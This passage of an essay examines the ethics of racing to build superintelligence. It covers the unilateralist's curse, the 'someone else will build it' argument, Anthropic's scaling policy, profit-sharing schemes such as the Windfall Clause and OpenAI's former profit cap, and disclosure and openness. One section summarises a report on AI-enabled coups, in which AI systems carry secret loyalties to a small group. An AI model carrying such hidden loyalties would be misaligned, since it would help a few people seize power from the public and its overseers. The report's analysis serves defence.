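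The teams could share their evidence and talk, though the evidence may be dangerous to share and people often still disagree afterwards. A team could also correct its estimate by asking how good the project is likely to be if nobody else wants to start it. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, where a typical project is as likely to be good as bad, each of four agents should act only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a forum post, objects that people wrongly think the unilateralist's curse affects all agents, however rational. Bostrom and colleagues agree that sufficiently rational agents could avoid it even without communicating, but they doubt that humans can do the calculation.

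Failing that, a team can keep its opinion and let the group decide what to do. Bostrom and colleagues call this "comply in action, defy in thought". If the five teams in the example took a majority vote, the project would go ahead by mistake only if at least three of them made the error, and the chance of that is 0.9%. Even letting the tallest person decide would lower the chance to 10%, from 41% when each team acts alone. Their real example of a group deciding together is the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research.

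Deference would also have kept Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, since most people with access to them would presumably have voted against releasing them. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it isn't clear whether the principle would have done more good than harm historically, because much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. They suspect, though, that the successes are easier to remember than the failures. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, treats the concession as a serious weakness in their case. It is a serious weakness for ordinary dissent, but a good average record for mavericks is little evidence about a project that might kill everyone, since that record could not include such a failure.

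Sometimes there is also nobody suitable to defer to. Existing institutions may be biased, or there may be no international law on the matter. If every team obeys its own government, the curse applies to governments instead of teams, and the project goes ahead in the country whose government favors it most.

A vote has a similar problem if only the teams able to carry out the project take part. People who think superintelligence is too dangerous to build mostly don't found companies to build it, so a poll of frontier developers would leave them out. Bostrom and colleagues consider giving a vote to everyone the project would affect, which would include the girl in Azerbaijan, but don't settle the question.

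The curse can also block agreements to stop. If a pause needs the consent of five teams, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the pause fails 41% of the time. A team that takes the principle seriously should therefore hesitate to be the only one to refuse a pause.

### The argument that someone worse will build it

The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom et al., this started Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated how likely the United States was to use the bomb offensively.

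People in AI make much the same argument as Rotblat did in wartime. It needs four premises:

1. If this team doesn't build superintelligence, another team will, about as soon.
2. This team would build it more safely, or for better purposes, than the other.
3. By taking part, this team doesn't speed up or worsen the race so much that its advantage disappears.
4. A team may put everyone at risk if they would otherwise face a greater risk.

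The argument can easily fail, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a rival working alone would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and this team would have a 10% chance. If this team joins and wins half the time, the risk falls from 20% to 15%. The benefit disappears if racing adds more than five percentage points to the risk from each team's AI. It also disappears if there is more than a one in four chance that the rival would stop too if this team stayed out, because the risk of staying out would then be less than three quarters of 20%, or 15%.

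### Would the other team really build it?

OpenAI's Sam Altman said in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible", which Häggström quotes as an example of this way of thinking. That isn't generally true. Scientists have been able to make gene-edited babies since 2018, but many countries forbid it. AI is harder to hold back, because it makes a lot of money and several companies already know how to build it. That is a reason to expect competitors now, but it doesn't show that they were always inevitable.

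Founders seem to have started new AI companies partly to protect the world from existing ones. Häggström, relying on a 2024 survey by Connor Leahy and colleagues, reports that DeepMind's founders set out in 2010 to create superintelligence for the benefit of all humanity. OpenAI's founders had a similar ideal in 2015 but distrusted DeepMind. Distrust of OpenAI then led to the founding of Anthropic in 2021 and xAI in 2023.

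This history is second-hand, and the founders no doubt also wanted money and interesting work. It does not show that AI would have stopped advancing without them. If DeepMind had stayed alone in the field, a company with no interest in safety might have entered later. But a founder who said in 2015 that the race was coming anyway was helping to start it.

Dubach writes in *Two Anthropics* that Anthropic's founders started from the claim that powerful AI would arrive whether or not safety-minded companies reached the frontier. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, finds the same view in Dario Amodei's January 2026 essay, and complains that Amodei in effect commits himself to racing because others will go ahead regardless. Later that year Amodei wrote that the policies Anthropic had so far supported, such as transparency laws and chip export controls, were not enough but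 had "felt like all that was possible". If he and others were sincere in calling for a slowdown in 2026, they must have thought that competitors might stop after all.

### Is this team the safer one?

Four companies can all believe that they are the most careful, but at most one of them can be right. The winner's curse suggests that founders will tend to overrate their own caution, because people with a modest view of theirs have little reason to start a rival company. Häggström also suspects that some companies have a "macho" belief that they can handle the alignment problem in time.

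Money makes it harder for them to notice the mistake. In late 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the funder Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, where he would help to design Claude's character. Carlsmith (2025), *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, explains his reasons for and against the move. When a reader asked why he would accept shares in a company whose safety he might have to judge, he replied that the conflict of interest was real, and that an employee with shares could lose a lot of money if the company dropped out of the race. He decided to accept the shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own security and family. He deserves credit for acknowledging the conflict, but conflicts like this are why outsiders shouldn't simply accept a developer's opinion of itself.

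Even a team that really is safer than its rivals may not be safe. Carlsmith considers Anthropic better than some of its competitors, yet he thinks the company has a serious chance of causing human extinction or playing an important part in it.

### Does joining speed up the race?

In the race model, an extra team usually makes a disaster more likely, even if its members are no worse than anyone else. In the first example, where enmity is 1 and nobody knows any team's capability, two teams produce no risk and four produce a 50% risk. The founding stories also suggest that enmity between the real teams is high, since several of the companies exist because their founders didn't trust somebody else with the technology.

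A newcomer can do some good that the model leaves out. Carlsmith's examples include research on the safety of the most advanced models, demonstrations of alarming behaviour, better industry standards, and support for regulation or a pause. He thinks these outweigh Anthropic's contribution to the race, and he feels worse about the world when he imagines it without Anthropic. He admits that this comparison has to allow for what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing, since many of them might be working on safety for governments, non-profits or other companies. He is also wary of any case for Anthropic that relies on it doing the right thing at great cost to its business.

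Carlsmith adds that his decision doesn't depend entirely on whether Anthropic does more good than harm. One employee can improve a harmful company, though he accepts that a new employee will usually strengthen whatever the company is already doing. This argument helps to justify joining an existing company as a safety researcher, but it is a much weaker justification for founding a company or training its next model.

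### Why Anthropic will not promise to stop alone

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains the company's fullest argument against stopping alone. Anthropic argues that if one responsible developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company accepts that this situation hasn't arisen yet but wants to prepare for it. It therefore separates what it will do whatever happens from the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the latter that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors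 were "blazing ahead".

The argument has some force, because a pause that changes nobody else's behaviour might only hand the lead to a worse team. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them ever stops. Anthropic has responded with conditional commitments. It aims to keep to the stricter measures if it can be confident that its relevant competitors are doing the same. Two developers who both made that commitment could stop together if each could check on the other, but without inspectors each might wait forever for proof. Anthropic says the best arrangement would be for third parties to decide whether each frontier developer's case for safety is good enough.

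According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Holden Karnofsky led the work on the new policy. In an interview that a reader quotes under Carlsmith's essay, he described how he would decide if he ran an AI company. If a system could do unlimited harm and showed clear signs of wanting to, he would stop. If he only suspected this, he would ask what a pause would achieve. It might shock governments into acting and competitors into stopping, or everyone might laugh and carry on. This is a sensible question, but it makes the safety of outsiders depend on a political guess by people who would lose a great deal of money if they stopped.

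### The best defence, and a rule against it

Carlsmith makes a better case for taking part than the companies do, because he gives up the weak arguments. He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thinks no developer has an adequate plan, because the best available one is to get lucky or have AIs solve the safety problem for us. He doesn't think medical and economic benefits justify the risk for anyone at present, and he suspects that even a completely selfish person would do better to wait a few years while safety improves.

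The only remaining justification he considers viable for trying to build superintelligence is that somebody else might build it instead. He proposes that governments and companies prevent everyone from building it until they understand far better how to do so safely. Until that happens, he doesn't think Anthropic has to shut down.

Carlsmith considers the objection that Anthropic should do what it wants all the others to do, as each prisoner should in a prisoner's dilemma (where both do better if neither betrays the other). He replies that this works only if the others reason in a similar way. Some competitors say openly that they would go ahead whatever anyone else did, so they wouldn't match Anthropic's restraint. He thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out alone and turn to advocacy or to safety research that it gives away. He wishes he were more confident that it would do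 so.

Häggström rejects this reasoning. In his lecture slides *AI risk as a global environmental problem* (2023), he proposed a "candidate" ethical principle that anyone about to build something they worry might kill all humans should back off, even if they suspect a neighbour of building the same thing. He addressed it to Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. In 2025 he added that "someone else will do it" may explain what the companies do without excusing it. He compared them to players who betray everyone in every round of a prisoner's dilemma.

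Nobody can get around the rule by overestimating their own caution or underestimating their rivals', which is an advantage. The rule also contradicts the fourth premise, that a team may endanger everyone if the alternative is worse. People accept similar rules elsewhere. For example, a doctor may not kill a patient for his organs, even if a clumsier surgeon would otherwise do it.

But it binds only the people who worry. If the worried teams obey and the careless ones don't, the careless ones will build superintelligence, and the girl in Azerbaijan may be in more danger than before. A defender of individual rights can say that the worried teams didn't put her in that danger, but someone who judges by expected value will give that little weight. The word "might" also needs a limit, since Häggström himself accepts that some risks are too small to forbid anything.

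The rule looks better given that it was meant for the leading developers. By 2023 Altman had spoken of "lights out for all of us" as the worst case, Amodei had put the risk at 10 to 25%, and both had signed a statement on the risk of extinction, as had Hassabis. If these three had backed off together, the claim that someone else would build it anyway would have been much weaker. Backing off would still have been a gamble on what everyone else would do, but Carlsmith's position is a gamble too, and the people in the village have no more say in his than in the other.

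## Sharing the gains and the power, 2014 to 2026

A team that goes ahead can at least promise outsiders a share of its gains. Developers have made this promise more readily than any promise to stop, because they give up little until the gains arrive. But outsiders may not be able to collect their share from whoever controls a superintelligence, and money alone would give them no say in what happens next.

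### The first promises, 2014 to 2018

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed the common good principle. Under this principle, as quoted in *Superintelligence 28*, part of an online reading guide to the book, people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals". Bostrom wanted people to agree on this early, before they knew who would gain most from breaking it. A contributor to a discussion published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, likewise argued that nearly everyone is comfortable saying humanity's most powerful creation should serve the common good, but whoever ends up controlling it might feel differently.

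In 2017 the institute held a conference at Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975, and published 23 principles. Three of them concern sharing: AI should benefit and empower as many people as possible, the prosperity it creates should go to all of humanity, and superintelligence should serve everyone rather than one state or organisation.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI pledged to use any influence over artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI added that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty requires someone, such as a trustee managing other people's money, to put those people's interests before their own.

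None of these promises requires anyone to pay a particular sum to a particular person. Bostrom's principle and the Asilomar list rely on the goodwill of those who endorse them. OpenAI's articles of incorporation bound it more firmly, because American state attorneys general can make a charity stick to its purpose. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposed a later plan to restructure the company, quotes that purpose as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity" rather than advancing anyone's private gain. But the purpose is so broad that the company is left to decide what counts as a benefit.

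### Why outsiders should get a share

In the paper that introduced the girl in Azerbaijan, Bostrom and colleagues tried to find reasons for sharing that people with very different politics could accept. They call their method a "vector field", after maps that show the wind as an arrow at every point. Each point here is a view that somebody already holds, and the arrow shows which way the prospect of superintelligence should move it. For example, one person might want governments to spend 30% of national income on redistribution and another only 2%, but both might conclude that they should want more if superintelligence arrives. The method doesn't show how far each view should move, so the two could still disagree about how much to spend.

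The most direct reason to share the gains from superintelligence is the risk it poses. Under Bostrom and colleagues' Risk Compensation Principle, policymakers should consider arranging payment for people exposed to a dangerous activity, in proportion to the harm they can expect. This matters most when nobody could fully compensate the victims afterwards, for instance because they would be dead. Applied to superintelligence, the principle leads to what Bostrom and colleagues call universal benefit, meaning that everyone alive at the transition, and anyone else it could harm, gets some share of the gains.

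They also caution that charging inventors for the risks they impose on others, without crediting them for the benefits, could discourage useful work, since new technology often helps people who never paid for it. AI developers could fairly cite this argument.

Someone who doesn't care about fairness might still want to share, as insurance. The philosopher John Rawls asked what rules people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Bostrom and colleagues point out that part of this ignorance is real, because nobody is sure who will build superintelligence first.

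Suppose ten countries each have an income of 1, and whichever gets superintelligence gains another 100. Suppose also that every doubling of income does a country the same amount of good. Without an agreement, each country has a one in ten chance of reaching 101, which is 6.7 doublings, so it gains 0.67 doublings on average. If the ten agree to split the gain, each is certain to have an income of 11, which is about 3.5 doublings, or about five times as much benefit as it could expect without the agreement.

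This reasoning weakens once somebody pulls ahead. In the example, a country that thought its chance of winning was above 52% would do better to refuse an equal split. By 2026 most of the leading developers were American, so the United States had much less reason to sign than it would have in 2014.

### How little generosity it might take

Sharing would also be much cheaper in a very rich world. Bostrom and colleagues imagine one where 5% of output would be enough to give each of the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018 $40,000 a year.

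- The payments would come to 7.6 billion × $40,000, or $304 trillion a year.
- If that is 5% of the world economy, the whole economy must be $304 trillion ÷ 0.05, or about $6 quadrillion.

The world produced $81 trillion in 2017, or $128 trillion after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries. The economy would therefore have to grow roughly 50 to 75 times, or about six doublings. Output per person doubled about every 35 years over the past century, and at that rate six doublings would take 210 years. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that emulated brains with human-level intelligence could allow the economy to double every year or even every month. In 2017, 5% of world output would have given each person only about $530.

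Such growth may never happen. Nobody could then pay the $40,000, but the enormous benefits that are supposed to justify the risk would not arrive either.

Bostrom and colleagues derive from this a principle they call "epsilon-magnanimity", after the letter mathematicians use for a very small positive number. If an extremely rich state could give everyone on Earth an excellent life for 0.1% of its output, giving 0.1% rather than nothing matters much more than giving 10% rather than 1%. The same goes for any value that costs little to satisfy and that hardly anyone opposes except because of the cost. A government that cares only slightly about farm animals may allow factory farming while meat is expensive to produce in other ways, but with enough wealth, even slight concern would lead it to end the practice.

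This demand is modest, and people could accept it because they are unsure which moral view is right, or because they would rather not be "a complete jerk". The demand also allows huge inequality. Bostrom and colleagues say that such a future could be brought about by many actors who each have some influence, or by a single extremely powerful actor who is slightly generous. Under a single ruler, the girl would live well only as long as the ruler chose to be generous.

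Their last principle on sharing, continuity, limits how much superintelligence should upset the distribution of wealth and power. They worry about concentration, where a few people end up with nearly everything, and permutation, where a person's present position is a poor guide to her future one. AI could cause concentration by replacing paid work, because wages are spread more evenly than income from capital. It could cause permutation by suddenly making some skills and companies worthless. Continuity would keep order and preserve the institutions people need to make and keep bargains.

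Continuity offers less to the very poor. Bostrom and colleagues note that if everyone swapped places at random, people at the bottom could expect to gain. A girl in a poor village might reasonably care much more about universal benefit than about continuity.

### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, turned the general idea into a promise that a company could sign. The company agrees in advance to donate part of its profits if they become extraordinarily large. The payments start when annual profits pass 0.1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. They then rise in brackets, as income tax does:

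- nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product
- 1% of any profits between 0.1% and 1%
- 20% of any profits between 1% and 10%
- 50% of any profits above 10%

O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The company owes nothing on the first $268 billion. It pays 1% of the next $2,412 billion, or $24.12 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2,320 billion, or $464 billion, for a total of $488.12 billion.

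That is just under a tenth of the profits. The table applies the same brackets to other levels of profit in the same economy and divides the money equally among eight billion people.

| Annual profit | Payment | Share of profit | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 trillion | $17 billion | 0.9% | $2 |
| $5 trillion | $488 billion | 9.8% | $61 |
| $26.8 trillion | $4.8 trillion | 18% | $606 |
| $134 trillion | $58 trillion | 44% | $7,300 |

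Even a company whose profits equalled half of world output would pay each person much less than $40,000. But equal division may not be the best use of the money. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open who should distribute it and suggest it might go first to people who lose their jobs to AI.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that company directors can promise such a gift despite their legal duty to act in the company's interest, because American courts defer to directors on charitable giving and judge a decision by what the directors knew at the time. If a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, the promise would have an expected cost of about $650 million in present value. They discount future payments at roughly 10% a year; at exactly 10%, the cost is nearer $1 billion. The biggest corporate donor of 2015 gave about $414 million in cash, also in 2010 dollars.

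They compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which seemed reasonable then and later earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax. The comparison shows that a company may legally promise something that turns out to be hugely expensive. It gives less reason to think such a promise would be enforced, since Zuckerberg ran the company that owed him the shares.

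O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxing the profits instead might be better overall. But a company can sign the clause without waiting for a political majority, and the money can be spent abroad, whereas governments spend most taxes at home. *Democratising AI* (2023) presents the clause as a middle way, partly because taxation might not capture enough of a monopoly's profits.

Another reason for sharing, according to the same paper, is that AI companies train their models on text and images that people produced over centuries. This would justify paying people according to what they contributed. The girl in Azerbaijan has probably contributed very little, but she bears as much of the risk as anyone, so she has a much better claim under the Risk Compensation Principle.

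### What payment cannot do

All these schemes pay out only if things go well, so the girl's promised share is worth nothing if the machine kills everyone.

A team could avoid this problem by paying in advance. Suppose the project has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and we value each life at only $1 million. The team would then owe each person $10,000, or $80 trillion for eight billion people, which is about what the whole world produced in 2017. No company could afford this, and some company heads have given higher probabilities, which would raise the bill further. Developers like profit-sharing partly because it avoids this bill.

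Paying people doesn't replace getting their permission, either. A man who wants to bet his neighbour's house at a casino needs her agreement first, even if he promises her half the winnings. And even her agreement might mean little if a sufficiently persuasive AI sought it.

The company's success may also make the promise unenforceable. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that a firm might find loopholes or deliberately break its word, and that the clause probably can't solve this alone. Courts can enforce a contract against an ordinary company because the state is stronger, but a company with a superintelligence might be stronger than the state. Compliance would then depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled the superintelligence, or of the superintelligence itself.

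### OpenAI's profit cap and what replaced it

OpenAI has made more promises about sharing than any other developer, and has had more time to keep them. According to Fortune (2026), the nonprofit described itself in its filings for 2016 and 2017 as free from any need to make a financial return, and wanted AI's benefits to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". Its present mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, no longer includes the word "evenly".

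In 2019 OpenAI created a profit-making subsidiary to raise money. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, said it expected lower caps for later investors, and promised anything above the cap to the nonprofit. TechCrunch pointed out at the time that a $10 million investment would not reach the cap until it had returned $1 billion. OpenAI explained in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that the cap would share benefits with society and also reduce the temptation to deploy something catastrophically dangerous for profit.

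OpenAI's profit cap seems to have weakened before it disappeared. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, cites press reports from 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a cap of 100 times would reach about 620 times after ten years. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* quotes Sam Altman's explanation, from May 2025, that OpenAI was abandoning the arrangement because it had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but no longer did.

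This is a poor reason for removing a cap. If many companies share the market and none earns enormous profits, the cap costs investors nothing and OpenAI has no need to remove it. The cap costs them money only if OpenAI does earn enormous profits, which is the case OpenAI designed it for.

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation, which must consider its stated mission as well as its shareholders. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation received 26% of the company in ordinary shares, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held 47%.

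As a simplified example, suppose investors had put in $10 billion, with their returns capped at 100 times that amount. They could have received at most $1 trillion, and the nonprofit would have received the rest.

| Total value of the company | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
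| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| $100 trillion | $99 trillion | $26 trillion |

The new arrangement is better for the nonprofit if OpenAI is only one of the world's most valuable companies, but much worse if it succeeds on the scale its founders had in mind when they promised to benefit everyone. The nonprofit also holds a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. OpenAI calls the possible addition "significant" but doesn't give its size, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap it would close.

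Taylor (2025), OpenAI's chair, announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that OpenAI's foundation would begin with a $25 billion commitment to health research and to making society more resilient to AI. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing for 2025. At the end of that year, the foundation held shares and share rights worth about $167 billion, making it the largest American charity by estimated assets. It had given away about $41 million, roughly $1 for every $4,000 it held.

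The restructuring was only two months old by then, and a charity can't quickly spend $167 billion held in unsold shares. The foundation has since hired more staff and set out more of its priorities. But $167 billion is only about $21 for each person on Earth, and the foundation has promised none of it to people merely because they bear the risk.

### Public funds and dividends in 2026

As OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, proposals for wider ownership multiplied. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (18 October 2026) announced a fund that would receive 5% of the company's shares if stockholders approved. For every 50% that Anthropic's value rises above a baseline, the board may add another 2%. The fund could support charities or pay money directly to specific groups, such as workers displaced by AI.

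The fund's eventual size depends on details that Anthropic has not explained. If the company grows tenfold and each step is 50% larger than the last, it passes five steps and the fund reaches 15%. If each step is half of the original baseline, it passes eighteen steps and the fund reaches 41%. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* notes that the company had not disclosed the baseline, the detailed governance of the fund or who would be eligible for payments. Anthropic would wholly own the fund, and the board could decide to add nothing.

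Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's seven founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* reports that the company estimates that roughly 20% of its shares are intended for the public good, once these pledges and a scheme that matches employees' donations are included. That is a lot by business standards, but it leaves the choice of what is good for the public mostly to people who have become rich from AI.

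Other proposals would give shares to governments. *OpenAI discusses 5% government stake ahead of planned IPO* (The American Bazaar, July 2026) reported that OpenAI was exploring giving the United States a 5% stake. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, describe a broader plan from Altman in which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI would each hand over 5%, worth about $800 billion in total. If the government sold a tenth of the shares each year while their price rose by 10% a year, it would raise about $1.4 trillion over a decade. Hill and Menke consider this far too little and want a permanent fund like Norway's, which spends only its returns.

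Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the American public should own 50% of the big AI companies (Hale 2026, *'The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us'*). Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, puts the resulting fund at $7 trillion. That is about $20,000 per American, compared with about $2,400 under Altman's plan. Cameron argues that Norway's model would not work for AI companies because they are too unlike the industries behind Norway's fund.

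Neither plan would give the girl in Azerbaijan anything. In Britain, *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026) argued for a national AI dividend fund. Malaysia's prime minister has asked two ministries to study one, according to Lowyat.NET's *PM: Govt Exploring AI Wealth Fund For Malaysians*. Elon Musk intends to give every child in America one share in SpaceX, which includes his AI business, according to Mint's *Safety net cue*. Each of these would help people in only one country. If the Sanders fund were shared equally among everyone in the world, each person would get about $875, but no American politician has much to gain from proposing that.

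Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies may want public shareholders as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. But a government that owns half of an industry loses money whenever it tells that industry to stop, and voters who receive dividends may object. A public stake could give people a larger share of the gains while making the catastrophe more likely.

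### Power is a separate problem

A person with $40,000 a year could still live under a government that she can't remove and that no longer needs her. Bostrom and colleagues argue that most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. They therefore want everyone to have some guaranteed power or inalienable rights, as well as income.

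Rulers have always depended on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire and officials can refuse to carry out orders, which is one reason why many coups fail. Bostrom and colleagues warned that automated security and surveillance could let a regime survive without that support. In 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined the danger in more detail in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought. They described several ways in which a small group could use AI to seize power:

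- A head of state or company could replace human staff with AI systems that are loyal to him personally.
- Somebody involved in building the systems could give them a secret loyalty, which would persist after governments and armies had adopted them.
- A few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade or attack while everyone else had something weaker.

The report's remedies include designing AI to refuse to help with a coup, letting outsiders check systems for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the strongest systems. A model that obeys its makers perfectly offers no protection if they attempt the coup, so the project team would have to accept these limits on its own leaders, which is much harder than giving away money.

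A seizure of power might also be harder to undo than in the past. In a discussion of the Asilomar principles published by the Future of Life Institute (2018), one contributor observed that medical advances could remove death as one of the main ways power changes hands.

OpenAI now talks more about power than it used to. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, promises to resist the concentration of power "in the hands of the few" and says AI companies should not make the key decisions alone. His list of principles no longer includes a fiduciary duty to humanity. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, want to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI. This would spread access to AI very widely, but customers who depend on one company for that access would not gain much power over the company.

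On paper, the OpenAI Foundation has such power because it appoints the directors of the business and can replace them at any time. But when the restructuring took effect, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the board of the business, and OpenAI planned to make only one more of them independent of the business within a year. With so much overlap, the foundation is unlikely to be a strong check on the business.

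The same problem arises between countries. Some critics fear that if the United States or China built superintelligence first, it would stop every other country from building it, by force if necessary. The nuclear powers already try to stop other countries from getting the bomb, but those countries can still invent medicines and build industries. Without superintelligence, a country might permanently fall behind in nearly everything and, even with generous aid, be unable to decide its own future.

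A country with a monopoly on superintelligence could reasonably argue for keeping it, because other people's superintelligences might be dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues think that avoiding catastrophe could require strict control of dangerous technology, or even a singleton, a single authority at the top of the world order. They want this option available only if nothing milder would work. The first country to succeed would probably decide whether milder measures would work, and keeping its monopoly would also serve its own interests.

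Altman and Pachocki would like an international organisation that helps coordinate the leading projects and can slow them down when necessary. If it had real authority over every project, it could decide how to control the technology instead of leaving that decision to whoever wins the race. The leading country would have to join before it was sure of winning, because nobody could force it to join afterwards.

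## What teams must disclose and what they may keep secret, 2015 to 2026

People can't claim a share of the gains, or object to the risk, if they don't know what a project team is doing. The girl in Azerbaijan needs somebody on her side, such as a government or a journalist, to know how dangerous the project is and whether anything has gone wrong. She has no use for a model's source code, but some of the information that would protect her would also help less careful teams catch up.

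Outsiders have the weakest claim to a team's research and model weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model and train away its safeguards. Nobody can recall them after release. Independent researchers who need to examine a model can do so on the team's own computers.

Everyone exposed to the risk has a claim to the test results and risk estimates, because without them nobody can sensibly agree or object. Most of the harm from disclosure comes from publishing the details of the tests. A test of whether a model can help make a pathogen contains questions that a terrorist would like answered, and a developer that sees the questions in advance can train its model to pass. The evaluator and the developer can both keep their secrets during testing. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes tests in which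 the evaluator never shows Google DeepMind its questions.

A team's progress in automating its own research is the best early warning of an intelligence explosion, so governments need to know about it while they can still act. But rivals could use the same information to see how far behind they are, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, that knowledge made the race more dangerous. This is a reason to inform a regulator or an outside evaluator before the public, but it doesn't justify complete secrecy.

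When an AI system breaks into someone's computers, the victim has the first claim to know, followed by anyone with the same weakness. Publishing the details at once could invite more attacks, which can justify delaying publication until the victim has fixed the weakness, but not a delay in telling the victim.

### Bostrom on openness

OpenAI started this debate when it launched in December 2015, promising to share any patents with the world and encourage its researchers to publish. Krakovna (2016) noted in *Clopen AI* that people worried about AI safety disagreed about how open AI research should be. Many feared, with good reason, that without openness a few people would build AGI and choose its values.

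Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) is the most careful early analysis of the subject. He found openness mostly good in the short term, because software costs almost nothing to copy and free code lets more people use what already exists. In the longer run, a company may invest less in research if competitors can copy the results, but openness also avoids duplicated work and attracts talented researchers, who like to publish. Bostrom guessed that a developer that chose to be more open would speed up progress somewhat.

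Whether faster progress is good depends partly on whom we count. Bostrom points out that nearly 1% of the world's population dies each year, so anyone who cares mainly about people now alive has a reason to hurry. Suppose openness brought superintelligence forward by a month and this prevented every death in that month, saving about 5 million people. That is about 0.06% of the eight billion people alive, so even on these generous assumptions, hurrying wouldn't be worth it if it raised the risk of extinction by more than about 0.06 percentage points.

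Bostrom worried more about how publication would affect races between AI teams. If everyone has the same algorithms, teams differ mainly in their computing power and data, and the leader's advantage shrinks. In his example, a safety mechanism takes six months to design and install after the rest of the AI works. A team with an eight-month lead could stop to add it and still be ahead. If publication had cut the lead to three months, the team would have to skip the work or let a less careful rival overtake it. A team with too small a lead would face the same choice over a safety measure that makes the AI run a hundred times slower.

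Supporters of openness reply that it prevents any one group from monopolising AI, and that many AIs could keep each other in check. Bostrom accepts that openness probably makes a monopoly less likely, but a small group might still gain one if the last step is a single clever idea added to shared knowledge. Having several AIs also might not protect humans. Modern humans competed with each other, but that did little to protect other human species, and AIs built from the same public code might all have the same flaw.

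He therefore judges openness separately for each kind of information. Sharing safety techniques and information about risks is "unambiguously good", provided that it doesn't reveal too much else. Outsiders are especially useful here because a team can more easily fool itself about safety than about capability. It will notice if its model can't write a program, but may not notice that a seemingly safe model is dangerous in situations nobody has tested. Openness about goals and governance is also generally welcome, since rivals who expect to benefit from a team's success have less reason to race it. Openness about capabilities helps society prepare and governments intervene, but it may also intensify the race.

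A team could be open early, when little is at stake, and become secretive later. Bostrom sees the appeal of this approach but notes that it undermines one of the main arguments for openness. If the team can stop sharing whenever it likes, its early openness doesn't guarantee that it will share anything when the technology becomes powerful.

### OpenAI's retreat

In January 2016, a month after OpenAI launched, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote in an email to Elon Musk that it would make sense to be less open as the company got closer to building AI. He explained that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from the results, and that it was fine not to share the science. Musk agreed. The public learned of the exchange only in 2024, when OpenAI published it during a dispute with Musk.

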